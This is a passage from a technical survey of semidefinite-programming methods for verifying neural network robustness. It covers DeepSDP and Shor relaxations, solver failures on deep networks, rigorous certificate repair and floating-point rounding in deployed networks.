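Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted ellipsoid as an additional constraint and optimise the slopes as well as the constant. The exact condition on the new multipliers is the matrix inequality σI ⪰ B, where B depends on the weights and the multipliers. Solving it for every layer would take too long, so they use a stronger condition, that σ is at least the largest row sum of the absolute values in B. No eigenvalue of B can exceed this sum, so the bound remains valid.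 Rescaling the rows and columns before adding makes the condition less strict. Most entries of B are zero in convolutional layers, which keeps the sums short.

The improvement was largest on five convolutional networks without Lipschitz training:

| Network | Radius | Withstood PGD | New method with branching | New method alone | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% (27 s) | 69% (10 s) | 42% (8 s) | 29.5% (109 s) |
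| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% (7 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 33% (8 s) | 2.5% (147 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% (40 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 24% (105 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% (49 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 9% (8 s) | 12.5% (122 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 42% (43 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 12.5% (118 s) |

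The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants certified no images on any of these networks, so these results do not depend on specially regularised weights. On the fully connected MNIST network from the 2025 test, the new method certified 44% of the images by itself and 49.5% with branching. Attacks set an upper limit of 50.5%.

### DeepSDP's place in these tests

None of these studies ran DeepSDP. Raghunathan and colleagues published before it existed, and the later studies compared relaxations of the Shor family, linear methods and Lipschitz bounds. Because the two programs are dual, the results of Dathathri and colleagues also apply to DeepSDP with activation limits but without coupling constraints. The studies did not measure how much coupling would raise the certified accuracy of trained classifiers. Coupling every pair of neurons would be difficult, since a network with 10,000 hidden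 neurons has about 50 million pairs.

### Tighter bounds or more branching

Researchers disagree about whether to use computing time on one tight bound for the whole problem or on many looser bounds for smaller cases. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe this as a trade-off between tightness and scale. They rank semidefinite bounds as tighter than neuron-by-neuron linear relaxations, but list semidefinite methods as scaling only to CIFAR-10, while the faster linear methods scale to Tiny ImageNet, a larger image dataset.

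Boyer and colleagues favour tighter bounds, arguing that linear bounds are often so weak that a branching search has to examine far too many cases. The results for Euclidean balls support this argument, because β-CROWN often used most of its time limit and still certified few images. A large perturbation lets many neurons switch on or off, and the search may have to split on each one.

For box-shaped input sets, the evidence favours linear methods with branching over semidefinite ones. Dathathri and colleagues reported large gains over a linear baseline, but these do not settle the question because the baseline had no branching. *β-CROWN* (2021) reported higher certified accuracy than semidefinite verifiers in about a thousandth of the time. Later work has made the linear approach faster still. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the regions being examined.

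Chiu and colleagues also combined the two approaches by putting their new bound into the branching search of α,β-CROWN. Each new case started from the multipliers of the case it came from, so it needed only a few optimisation steps. They kept the ellipsoid constraint's multipliers fixed at the values found for the whole problem, so they calculated the most computationally demanding term only once. On the small MNIST network with ordinary training, branching raised the certified accuracy from 69% to 86.5%, while the same kind of search with purely linear bounds reached 29.5%.

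## Solver experiments on deep networks

The exact DeepSDP and Shor bounds are equal at every depth, but a solver may fail to compute either one for a deep network. Ueda and colleagues attribute such failures to a loss of strict feasibility in the Shor relaxation. Interior-point solvers approach the optimum through positive definite matrices, so the feasible set must contain some.

### Measuring the margin

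Ueda and colleagues write the relaxation in a standard form in which the slack of each inequality is an extra diagonal entry of the matrix. They look for the largest λ such that some feasible matrix remains positive semidefinite after they subtract λ from every diagonal entry. This λ, the margin, is positive exactly when the relaxation is strictly feasible.

Ueda and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels to keep the semidefinite programs small. For each depth and dataset, they tested five networks on ten images, which gave 50 problems. They computed activation bounds with α-CROWN and deleted every neuron whose upper bound was zero. They solved the programs with SDPA-GMP using 512-bit numbers, which carry about 154 decimal digits instead of the usual 16.

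| Layers | MNIST: average margin | MNIST: solved | Fashion-MNIST: average margin | Fashion-MNIST: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 98% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 98% |
| 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 94% |
| 10 | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 18% | −2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26% |
| 12 | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2% | −6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% |
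| 16 | −1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | −9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0% |

The exact margin cannot be negative, because any real run of the network gives a feasible matrix with λ = 0. The computed negative values are therefore numerical errors, and from ten layers on the margin is zero to within those errors. Up to eight layers, the margin fell by a factor of 12 to 32 for every two layers added. If that trend continued, the margin at ten layers would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, too small for this test to detect.

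The "solved" columns count how often the margin test itself finished. Ueda and colleagues attribute the drop at ten layers to a lack of strict feasibility, but the test program always has strictly feasible points, for example with λ = −1. Its dual has none because they write λ as a difference of two nonnegative variables, so their formulation of the test may have caused some of the unfinished runs.

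They also measured one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification studies, this time in ordinary precision. Three networks with two layers had margins of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ and −1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one with nine layers had a margin of −1.8 × 10⁻⁴. They interpreted these margins as a loss of strict feasibility in all four problems. But the last value shows an error of at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is larger than either positive margin, so these four runs are weak evidence of that loss.

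### Two proven causes

Imposing an upper limit of zero on a neuron makes strict feasibility impossible, because the limit forces the diagonal entry V[zz] to be zero and a positive definite matrix has no zeros on its diagonal. Ueda and colleagues conclude that any neuron that is inactive on the whole input set has this effect, and that finding all such neurons in advance requires solving the original problem.

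The conclusion goes further than the proof, which needs the imposed limit to be zero. Let z = max(0, x) with x between −3 and −1, so that the neuron is always inactive, and suppose the computed limits are 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. The matrix with rows

(1, −2, 0.02),

(−2, 4.5, 0.01),

(0.02, 0.01, 0.01)

is positive definite and satisfies every inequality of the relaxation strictly. An undetected inactive neuron therefore does not destroy strict feasibility, and Ueda and colleagues had already deleted the detected ones.

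The other cause is a neuron with small weights. If w is the neuron's weight vector and b its bias, the smallest eigenvalue of any feasible V is at most

(1 + T)(|w|² + b²),

where T is their bound on the trace of the preceding layer's block. A single neuron with tiny weights and bias is enough to make the margin tiny. But this limit is still positive unless w and b are both zero, and T can grow quickly from layer to layer, so the formula does not explain why the margin shrinks with depth.

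In exact arithmetic, the relaxation without limits on the hidden layers is strictly feasible whenever every neuron has a nonzero weight vector and every input interval has positive width. In the sphere picture, we can place the input vectors strictly inside their balls, tilted away from e in independent directions. Each pre-activation vector in the next layer is then also tilted, so the top of its sphere is strictly higher than both the origin and the pre-activation vector. A point on the sphere near the top, displaced slightly in a new direction, satisfies both ReLU inequalities strictly and is linearly independent of all earlier vectors. Repeating this for every neuron gives a positive definite V.

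With bounds on the hidden layers, the construction still works close to a real run of the network, as long as the bounds leave some room around the value of each active neuron and above zero for each inactive one. Bounds from α-CROWN usually leave this room, so Ueda and colleagues probably measured a very small margin at ten layers rather than the absence of one.

Narrow intervals can explain small margins. If a variable lies between l and u, its variance in the relaxation is at most (u − l)²/4, and the margin cannot exceed that variance. An input that may change by 0.01 in either direction therefore limits the margin to 10⁻⁴, however deep the network is. If the weights shrink the differences between inputs from layer to layer, the limits for later neurons can be much stricter.

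Another test by Ueda and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the ReLU equations, leaving mainly the activation limits and the linear inequalities, the average margin still fell to 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 16 layers. Removing constraints cannot lower a problem's margin, so the full relaxation probably had an even smaller margin.

### Success rates and the price of each remedy

The main solver experiment covered 350 problems, 50 for each depth, using full-size MNIST images and SDPA, the ordinary-precision version of the solver. A problem counted as solved if the gap between the primal and dual objectives fell below 10⁻⁶, whether or not the bound proved the image robust. Ueda and colleagues compared five modified programs with the standard Shor relaxation and the layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues. All seven programs solved every problem for networks with two or four layers.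 The table gives the success rates for the deeper networks.

| Layers | Standard Shor | Layer-based | Hidden limits removed | ReLU equation loosened | Leaky ReLU | Diagonal scaling | Weight scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
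| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The standard relaxation failed on 144 of the 350 problems, or 41%. Removing the hidden limits solved 127 of these, the 88% reported in the paper's abstract.

This remedy keeps the limits on the input but removes them from all hidden neurons. The result is still a valid upper bound, because the ReLU constraints already describe the network. Brown and colleagues' exact program, for example, has no hidden limits. With the hidden limits removed, SDPA solved all 50 problems at 12 layers, even though the average margin at that depth was still zero within numerical error. The margin and solver tests used different image sizes and precisions, so their margins may differ, but a tiny margin evidently does not always prevent a solver from succeeding.

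The loosened ReLU equation requires only that V[z(z − s)] lie between −ε and ε, with ε = 0.01. This remedy was the second most successful, but it loosened the bounds the most. In the one-neuron example with an input between −5 and 1, the bound rises only from 1.125 to 1.13. But if the pre-activation is known to be 0, the loosened equation allows z² = 0.01, so z can be 0.1, and later layers can amplify this error.

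In DeepSDP, the same change adds ε Σ|λᵢ| to the bound, so large multipliers for the ReLU equations worsen the bound, which keeps them from growing without limit. Perturbing constraints to gain strict feasibility is not always safe. *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* (2017) gives an example with a duality gap, in which the perturbed optimum tends to 1 as the perturbation vanishes, although the true optimum is 0. The Shor relaxation has no duality gap and its feasible set is bounded, so the loosened bound returns to the Shor bound as ε goes to 0.

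The leaky ReLU remedy allows z to be slightly negative when s is negative, down to 0.01s. It loosened the relaxation only slightly, but the solver solved about as few problems with it as with the layer-based relaxation. In the one-neuron example, the lower bound changes from 0 to −0.05 and the upper bound stays at 9/8.

The two scaling methods rescale the variables without loss in exact arithmetic. Diagonal scaling multiplies the matrix on both sides by a diagonal matrix built from the upper limits. Weight scaling divides each layer's weights by that layer's smallest row norm and corrects for this in the last layer. As printed, the weight scaling formula preserves the network's output only if the biases are zero, because each bias must also be scaled by the factors of all earlier layers. Neither method can make a problem strictly feasible if it isn't already, and at eight and ten layers the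 solver solved fewer problems with either method than with the standard relaxation.

Diagonal scaling also cannot shift an interval, so a neuron with values between 10 and 10.001 still has a narrow interval after division by 10.001. Dathathri and colleagues had shifted and stretched every interval to run from −1 to 1, which would remove this source of small margins, but Ueda and colleagues did not test that transformation.

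### Whether hidden limits are worth keeping

Ueda and colleagues conclude that earlier work adopted the hidden limits "without solid reasons" and that the limits bring no benefit. In their comparison, removing the limits reduced tightness only slightly relative to the layer-based relaxation. But they averaged only over problems that every method solved. The layer-based relaxation solved 2% of the problems at ten layers and none beyond, so the average comes almost entirely from networks with at most eight layers and doesn't measure the loss of tightness on the deeper networks, where removing the limits is needed.

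Small examples show that the loss can be large. In the one-neuron example, the limit 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 lowers the bound from 9/8 to the exact value, 1. Now send the output through further ReLUs, each with weight 1 and no bias. They change nothing in the network, since the output is never negative, and the true maximum remains 1. Without hidden limits, each extra sphere lets the vector turn further towards e while losing little of its length. For L ReLUs in a row, the Shor bound is the maximum of

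(3 − 2 cos ψ) cosᴸ(ψ/L)

over angles ψ between 0° and 90°, where ψ is the angle between e and the first output vector. This gives 1.125 for one ReLU, 1.56 for two, 1.95 for three and 2.71 for twelve, and it approaches 3 as the chain grows. With the limits from interval arithmetic the bound is 1 at every depth.

The loss depends on the input interval. If the interval's centre is nonnegative, the bound equals the upper end and is therefore exact, even without hidden limits. So we can't infer from the chain how large the loss is for a typical trained network. But Raghunathan and colleagues had good reason to include the limits, since without them their relaxation certified almost nothing on a trained multi-layer classifier.

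Activation limits can also help a solver. Xue and colleagues ran DeepSDP on a trained network that predicts the motion of a pole on a cart, and joined copies of it end to end to predict several steps ahead. With the ReLU constraints alone, the solver found no bound on the ratio ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖, and the program became solvable only after they added activation limits. In exact arithmetic, large enough multipliers should certify some finite ratio, by the same construction that makes DeepSDP strictly feasible for half-spaces, so the reported infeasibility was probably numerical.

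A verifier could use both programs by first solving the relaxation with limits on hidden neurons, then dropping the limits only if the solver fails. It could also keep the limits for just the few neurons where they matter most. Ueda and colleagues either kept all the limits or removed them all.

### What the failures mean for DeepSDP

The two theoretical bounds are equal despite these results, because strict feasibility on one side is enough for a zero gap, and DeepSDP is always strictly feasible. If the Shor relaxation is not strictly feasible, however, DeepSDP may have no best certificate, as in the earlier examples where it approached its optimal value without attaining it.

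A small positive margin causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose some feasible V satisfies every inequality with at least μ to spare. By the weak duality identity, the nonnegative multipliers of an optimal certificate then add up to at most

(d* − V[cᵀf])/μ,

where d* is the optimal bound. If the numerator is 1, this limit is about 50,000 for the average MNIST margin at two layers and about 280 million at eight. The multipliers need not be that large, but nothing in the theory rules it out. With only 16 digits, a solver can lose most of its accuracy when it multiplies such numbers by small constraint errors.

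Verification does not always need the best certificate. If the specification holds by a wide margin, a threshold d well above d* may have a certificate with moderate multipliers. Ueda and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it converged to the optimum, so some of their failed runs might still have proved an image robust.

DeepSDP has run on much deeper networks. Xue and colleagues used MOSEK with activation limits and report running times for up to 30 steps of the cart network, which has four hidden layers of 40 neurons per step, or 120 hidden layers in total. Depth alone did not stop the solver from returning an answer. Xue and colleagues do not report how close to optimal the solutions were, so the experiment does not contradict the failures at ten layers.

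Higher precision is another possible remedy. Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, compared ordinary and extended precision on three small polynomial problems, not on neural networks. For one of them, the exact value at order 11 is −0.0101. MOSEK returned −0.0153, while an extended-precision solver matched the known formula to nearly all printed digits. Extended precision takes far more computing time. Ueda and colleagues used it only for the margin test, so it is unknown how many of the 144 failures it would have fixed.

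A more systematic repair is *facial reduction*, which restricts the program to the smallest face of the positive semidefinite cone that contains all feasible matrices. *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates it with 2×2 matrices whose last diagonal entry must be zero, which forces the off-diagonal entries to be zero. Deleting the last row and column leaves a strictly feasible problem. Deleting a neuron whose upper limit is zero is the same operation.

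Ueda and colleagues did not try the general method of facial reduction, because finding the face requires solving further semidefinite programs that may also be unstable. *Solving SDP Completely with an Interior Point Oracle* (2015) adds that facial reduction restores strict feasibility for only one of the primal and dual problems. That would suffice for ReLU verification, because DeepSDP is already strictly feasible and remains so on the smaller face. But facial reduction cannot enlarge a margin that is small but positive, and such margins are probably more common here.

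All the success rates come from interior-point solvers on networks with 20 neurons per layer. Ueda and colleagues expect a small margin to cause more trouble for first-order methods, but did not test any. Dathathri and colleagues' method gets a valid bound from any nonnegative multipliers, so it can stop early and does not require the optimum to be attained. Zhang and colleagues' rank-two method does not search for positive definite matrices. Neither group measured how its method behaves as the margin shrinks.

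Ueda and colleagues also did not test coupling constraints, which could reduce the margin further. As in the earlier example, coupling makes the output vectors of two identical neurons equal, so two rows of V are identical and no feasible matrix is positive definite. Merging the two neurons solves this case, but a trained network may contain neurons that are only nearly identical. Coupling would then leave a small margin, and merging would not fix that.

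## From floating-point solver output to a valid certificate

A DeepSDP certificate proves a bound only if its multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality exactly. Semidefinite solvers usually calculate with about 16 digits and stop once the remaining violation is small, typically around 10⁻⁸. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, lists four reasons why their output is only approximate: the solver stops before it reaches a solution, the program may have no strictly feasible point, the program may be ill-conditioned (small changes in the data cause large changes in the solution), and every operation rounds. When a solver reports "feasible", the multipliers are therefore only known to nearly satisfy the inequality, and this doesn't prove the bound.

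### A certificate that fails in the fifth decimal

The six-neuron network on the unit disc, with its DeepSDP bound of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12132, is small enough to check by hand. Give all six ReLU equations the same multiplier λ and the disc constraint the multiplier γ. The certificate must satisfy

d − Σzᵢ − γ(1 − |x|²) + λΣzᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0 for all x and z.

For fixed x, the left side is smallest at zᵢ = sᵢ/2 + 1/(2λ). The six pre-activations add up to zero and their squares add up to 3|x|², so the minimum is

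(d − γ − 3/(2λ)) + (γ − 3λ/4)|x|².

The certificate is valid exactly when both brackets are nonnegative. The best choice is λ = √2 and γ = 3√2/4.

Rounding these values to four decimals gives λ = 1.4142, γ = 1.0607 and d = 2.1213. The second bracket is then positive, at 0.00005. But d − γ is 1.0606, while 3/(2λ) is about 1.06067, so the first bracket is negative and the proof fails. No choice of multipliers would make the proof work for d = 2.1213, because that value is slightly below the best bound these constraints can give.

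The fractions λ = 7/5, γ = 21/20 and d = 297/140 ≈ 2.12143 make both brackets exactly zero. They give the identity

297/140 − Σzᵢ = (21/20)(1 − |x|²) − (7/5)Σzᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) + (7/5)Σ(zᵢ − sᵢ/2 − 5/14)²,

which is a complete proof and gives up only about 0.0001.

After rounding, increasing d may not be enough to make the expression nonnegative for every x. With γ = 1.0606 instead of 1.0607, the second bracket is −0.00005, and the expression is negative for large enough x whatever the value of d. But the allowed inputs satisfy |x| ≤ 1, so the second term is at least −0.00005. Increasing the bound by 0.00005 compensates for this, provided the proof uses |x| ≤ 1.

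### Repairing the bound

We can repair any approximate certificate with the same idea. We first set to zero every negative multiplier that should be nonnegative. We then compute DeepSDP's matrix M from the resulting multipliers and find a number δ ≥ 0 such that the largest eigenvalue of M is at most δ. This implies vᵀMv ≤ δ|v|² for every vector v.

Now let v = (x⁰, …, xᴸ, 1) contain the activations from a real run of the network, and suppose that |v|² ≤ R for all such runs. As in the soundness proof, the terms for the input set and the activation functions are nonnegative. The remaining term, 2(cᵀf(x) − d), can therefore be at most δR, so

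cᵀf(x) ≤ d + ½δR.

This holds however inaccurate the solver was. A poor solution gives a weak bound, but not a false one.

For the rounded six-neuron certificate, δ is about 0.00008. The input contributes at most 1 to |v|², the final entry contributes 1, and the six outputs contribute at most 3/2 because one neuron in each opposite pair is always zero. So R = 3.5, and the repaired bound is about 2.12144.

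In general, R can be computed from activation limits as 1 plus the sum of the largest possible squares of all inputs and activations. For the digit classifier with 1,135 rows, R is at most 1,135 if all inputs and activations lie between −1 and 1. An eigenvalue error of 10⁻⁸ then adds less than 0.00001 to the bound. But if interval arithmetic gives each of the 350 hidden neurons an upper limit of 1,000, R is about 350 million and the same error adds 1.75, which can exceed the correct label's lead. Tight limits on the hidden neurons are therefore useful even when the semidefinite program omits them to help the solver. They can be used afterwards to compute R without affecting strict feasibility.

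One can also use a separate allowance δᵢ for each row. If adding δᵢ to the i-th diagonal entry of −M for every i makes the matrix positive semidefinite, the bound rises by ½Σδᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is an upper limit on vᵢ². Dathathri and colleagues used the eigenvalue form of the dual, which includes this correction at every step, after rescaling so that each rᵢ is 1.

Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, prove a version for arbitrary semidefinite programs. Their correction multiplies the number of rows by the eigenvalue error and an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of any feasible matrix. A network certificate does not need the number of rows, because only matrices of the form vvᵀ matter, whose single nonzero eigenvalue is |v|². With R as the eigenvalue bound, their formula would make the six-neuron correction nine times larger.

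If no such limit is known, Jansson and colleagues accept only multipliers whose matrix has no negative eigenvalue. When the solver's answer fails this test, they tighten the matrix inequality slightly and solve again. Roux recommends tightening the inequality from the start and calls this padding. DeepSDP always has strictly feasible multipliers, so padding is always possible. Requiring M ⪯ −pI instead of M ⪯ 0 raises the best bound by at most ½p times the largest trace of a feasible Shor matrix, which is finite.

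### Bounding an eigenvalue rigorously

A standard eigenvalue routine returns an approximation of δ with no guaranteed error bound. Interval arithmetic can provide guaranteed bounds if the computer rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It works well for short calculations, such as the entries of M, but in a long matrix elimination the intervals can become too wide to determine signs.

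The Cholesky decomposition is a better test. It writes a symmetric matrix A as UᵀU, where U is upper triangular, and takes one square root per row. In exact arithmetic, A is positive definite exactly when every number under a root is positive. For the six-neuron matrix −½M, with the hidden neurons first, these numbers are λ (six times), γ − 3λ/4 (twice) and d − γ − 3/(2λ). The rounded certificate fails the test at the last root.

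In floating-point arithmetic, the decomposition can succeed on a matrix that is not positive definite. Rump showed in 2006 how large a safety margin rules this out. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, use the margin

c = (s + 1)ε·tr(A)/(1 − (2s + 2)ε) + 4(s + 1)(2(s + 2) + max Aᵢᵢ)η,

where s is the number of rows, tr(A) is the sum of the diagonal entries, ε = 2⁻⁵³ is the relative rounding error and η = 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ covers extremely small numbers. If one subtracts c from every diagonal entry and the floating-point decomposition still succeeds, A is positive definite. For 1,135 rows and diagonal entries of about 1, c is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the usual solver tolerance.

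If −M + δI passes the test, the smallest eigenvalue of −M is proven to be above −δ. One starts with the approximate value of δ and increases it until the test succeeds. If each computed entry of M may be wrong by up to e, subtracting another s·e from the diagonal covers that error too.

The exact six-neuron certificate cannot pass this test, because its two zero brackets make the matrix only semidefinite. A slightly weaker certificate, with λ = 1.4, γ = 1.0501 and d = 2.1216, passes easily because the smallest eigenvalue of −½M is about 0.00004, while c is about 10⁻¹⁴.

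The activation limits also need careful rounding. If rounding makes an upper limit slightly too small, the constraint built from it is false, and even an exact solution of the matrix inequality does not certify the output set. Wrongly classifying a neuron as always active during preprocessing has the same effect. Rounding all limits outwards before building the program avoids both errors.

### How often solvers mislead

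Jansson and colleagues tested their method on 85 problems from SDPLIB, a standard collection of semidefinite programs. Of these, 32 were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make them infeasible. The solver SDPT3 gave seven warnings, two of them on well-posed problems, so it gave no warning on 27 of the 32 ill-posed ones. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a result is reliable.

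A three-row example compares the answers of the solver SDPT3 with the exact ones. For one choice of data, the true minimum is 0, but an optimal matrix must contain an entry of 100 million. SDPT3 returned −0.992 for the program and −0.984 for its dual, without a warning. For another choice, the objective has no lower limit, but SDPT3 returned a dual value of −1.04 and reported that the program was infeasible. That value is not a valid lower bound, whereas the rigorous method returned −∞.

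The rigorous method found a finite lower bound for all 85 library problems, with a median extra time of 4.5% of the solver's own time. A lower bound in a minimisation corresponds to DeepSDP's upper bound, since both come from multipliers. Rigorous upper bounds for the library problems took 2.4 times as long as the solver and were infinite for all 32 ill-posed problems, but a network verifier doesn't need them.

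The rigorous method found valid bounds even for the ill-posed library problems, which had strictly feasible multipliers but no strictly feasible matrix. DeepSDP is in the same situation when the Shor relaxation loses its strictly feasible points, so this result is encouraging for deep networks.

The extra time also seems acceptable for a problem the size of a small classifier. On another problem, whose matrix had 1,001 rows, the solver took 3,688 seconds and computing the rigorous lower bound took another 45. Sometimes, though, the bound took longer than the solve. On control9, it took 636 seconds after a 239-second solve, probably because the first multipliers failed the eigenvalue test and the software had to solve a tightened program.

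Users of semidefinite solvers in program verification have had more trouble. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, found that existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming often did not meet their needs for finding invariants, which are conditions that remain true however often a program repeats a loop.

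Roux gives an example of a false invariant. The program starts with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5² and repeatedly replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁. The numerical method proposed that

1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 0.0000005x₁⁴ − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005x₂⁴

always stays nonnegative. Starting from (1.06, 1.06), three repetitions lead to about (−1.594, 1.594), where the polynomial is about −2.4. The error is far larger than the solver's tolerance, so one cannot simply assume that a small violation of the constraints leads to a small error in the conclusion.

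### Exact rational certificates

A certificate with rational entries avoids rounding error in the proof. For DeepSDP, such a certificate exists for every rational threshold d above the optimal value. Averaging nearly optimal multipliers with strictly feasible ones, with a small weight on the latter, gives multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality strictly, so all sufficiently close rational multipliers satisfy it too. The network's stored weights are binary fractions, so M then has rational entries, and exact elimination can check whether it satisfies the inequality.

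Sum-of-squares certificates from the higher-order hierarchies need an extra step because their matrices must reproduce the coefficients of a given polynomial exactly, and rounding each entry separately would break this match. Peyrl and Parrilo's method rounds the matrix to fractions and then projects it onto the set of matrices that satisfy the coefficient equations, which keeps the entries rational. The result is still positive semidefinite if the total shift from rounding and projection is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix.

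DeepSDP's multipliers do not have to satisfy any equations, so rounding them is enough. In the split versions of the program, the blocks must add up to M, and rounding can break that equality. A checker can avoid this problem by discarding the blocks and testing the full matrix M computed from the multipliers.

Exact arithmetic becomes slow for large matrices because the numbers get long. In exact elimination, each diagonal entry is a ratio of two determinants. For a matrix with 1,135 rows and 50-bit integer entries, the last determinant can have more than 50,000 bits. Jansson and colleagues showed the effect on dense linear programs. Within an hour, three packages based on rational arithmetic solved problems with 200 variables and 200 constraints, while a floating-point solver with rigorous error bounds solved problems with 1,500 of each.

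Rounding to fractions also fails when the only solutions are irrational. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, address this case by constructing a system of polynomial equations from a sufficiently accurate approximate solution. This happens in the six-neuron example at its optimal bound, because with a shared λ only λ = √2 proves 3/√2. Monniaux and Corbineau treat the related case where solutions exist but form a set with no interior. DeepSDP users can usually avoid both cases by accepting a slightly larger d, so these cases matter only if the specification's threshold equals the best provable bound.

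### Certificates that a proof assistant checks

A program that checks certificates may contain errors. A proof assistant reduces this risk by checking every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Martin-Dorel and Roux built a certificate checker for polynomial inequalities in the proof assistant Coq. An ordinary solver computes a candidate sum-of-squares matrix, which the checker does not assume is correct. The checker bounds the mismatch between the polynomial's coefficients and those the matrix produces, subtracts a corresponding amount from the matrix's diagonal, and runs the floating-point Cholesky test. The proof that this test is reliable takes six pages on paper and 5,100 lines in Coq.

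They tried the checker on 42 problems with two to eight variables, including at least three false statements. It proved 27, each within 15 minutes. None of the three other methods that ran inside a proof assistant proved more than 17. An exact method by Monniaux and Corbineau, run without a proof assistant, proved 20, including two that the floating-point checker missed.

Running the procedure inside Coq typically took 10 to 50 times as long as running it outside, mostly because Coq simulated every floating-point operation in software. On one problem with three variables and degree 20, the procedure finished in 151 seconds outside Coq but ran out of time inside it. Roux's 2022 version can also use the processor's own floating-point operations.

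These matrices were much smaller than those of image classifiers. With three variables and degree 20, the main matrix has 286 rows. A Cholesky decomposition of the digit classifier's 1,135-row matrix would take about 60 times as many operations. A machine-checked DeepSDP proof would also need a formal version of the soundness theorem and of the calculation that turns weights and multipliers into M. Both are elementary, and one formal proof would cover all networks.

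### The deployed network rounds too

Even an exact, machine-checked certificate proves a statement about real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. The first difference is in the weights. Two of the weight directions in the six-neuron network contain √3/2, which cannot be stored exactly in binary. The closest 32-bit number is slightly smaller, and the certificate with γ = 21/20 remains valid for it. If the stored value were 0.866026, which is slightly larger, γ would have to be at least 1.0500014, and the certificate would fail. The verifier must therefore use the deployed network's exact weights, after any conversion to a shorter number format.

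The second discrepancy arises each time the network runs. Take a network with a single neuron,

z = max(0, x + 16,777,216) and f(x) = z − 16,777,216,

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic f(x) = x, and DeepSDP can prove that x − f(x) ≤ 0.1. But 16,777,216 is 2²⁴, and above it the 32-bit format can represent only even whole numbers. Adding x therefore leaves the large number unchanged, and the deployed network returns 0 for every input. At x = 1 it violates the proven property by 0.9.

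The order of addition also affects the result. If a neuron adds x, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ from left to right, the sum is 0, but if it adds the two large numbers first, the sum is x. Software libraries choose the order for speed, and the choice can differ between processors, so the same weights can compute different functions on different machines.

Several studies have exploited such effects. Jia and Rinard constructed images that a classifier got wrong although a verifier had declared them safe. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that a verifier missed because of its own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues (2025) showed that verifiers with correct mathematical proofs can still give wrong answers about deployed networks, because the deployment environment affects precision and the order of operations. These results show that an attacker who supplies the network can defeat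 a verifier that ignores rounding. They do not measure how often such failures occur with ordinary networks, because the researchers searched for failures or designed networks to produce them.

### Putting a rounding margin into the certificate

ReLU itself causes no rounding error, because it returns either its input or zero. All errors in a hidden layer arise in the pre-activations. For a neuron that adds n terms, counting the bias as one, standard error analysis bounds the difference between the computed and the exact sum by

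τ = nu/(1 − nu) · Σ|terms|,

where u is the relative rounding error, 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. This holds for any order of the additions (apart from a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero). It does not cover fast convolution methods that combine inputs before multiplying, which need their own error bound.

An existing certificate can absorb these errors without a new semidefinite program. Insert the computed activations into the certificate's identity, and let eᵢ be the rounding error of neuron i. The ReLU equation zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) = 0 becomes zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) = zᵢeᵢ, where sᵢ is the exact sum for the computed activations of the layer before. The inequality zᵢ ≥ sᵢ can fail by at most τᵢ, and zᵢ ≥ 0 still holds. Without coupling, the computed output is therefore at most

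d + Σ(|λᵢ|uᵢ + |νᵢ|)τᵢ + τ_out,

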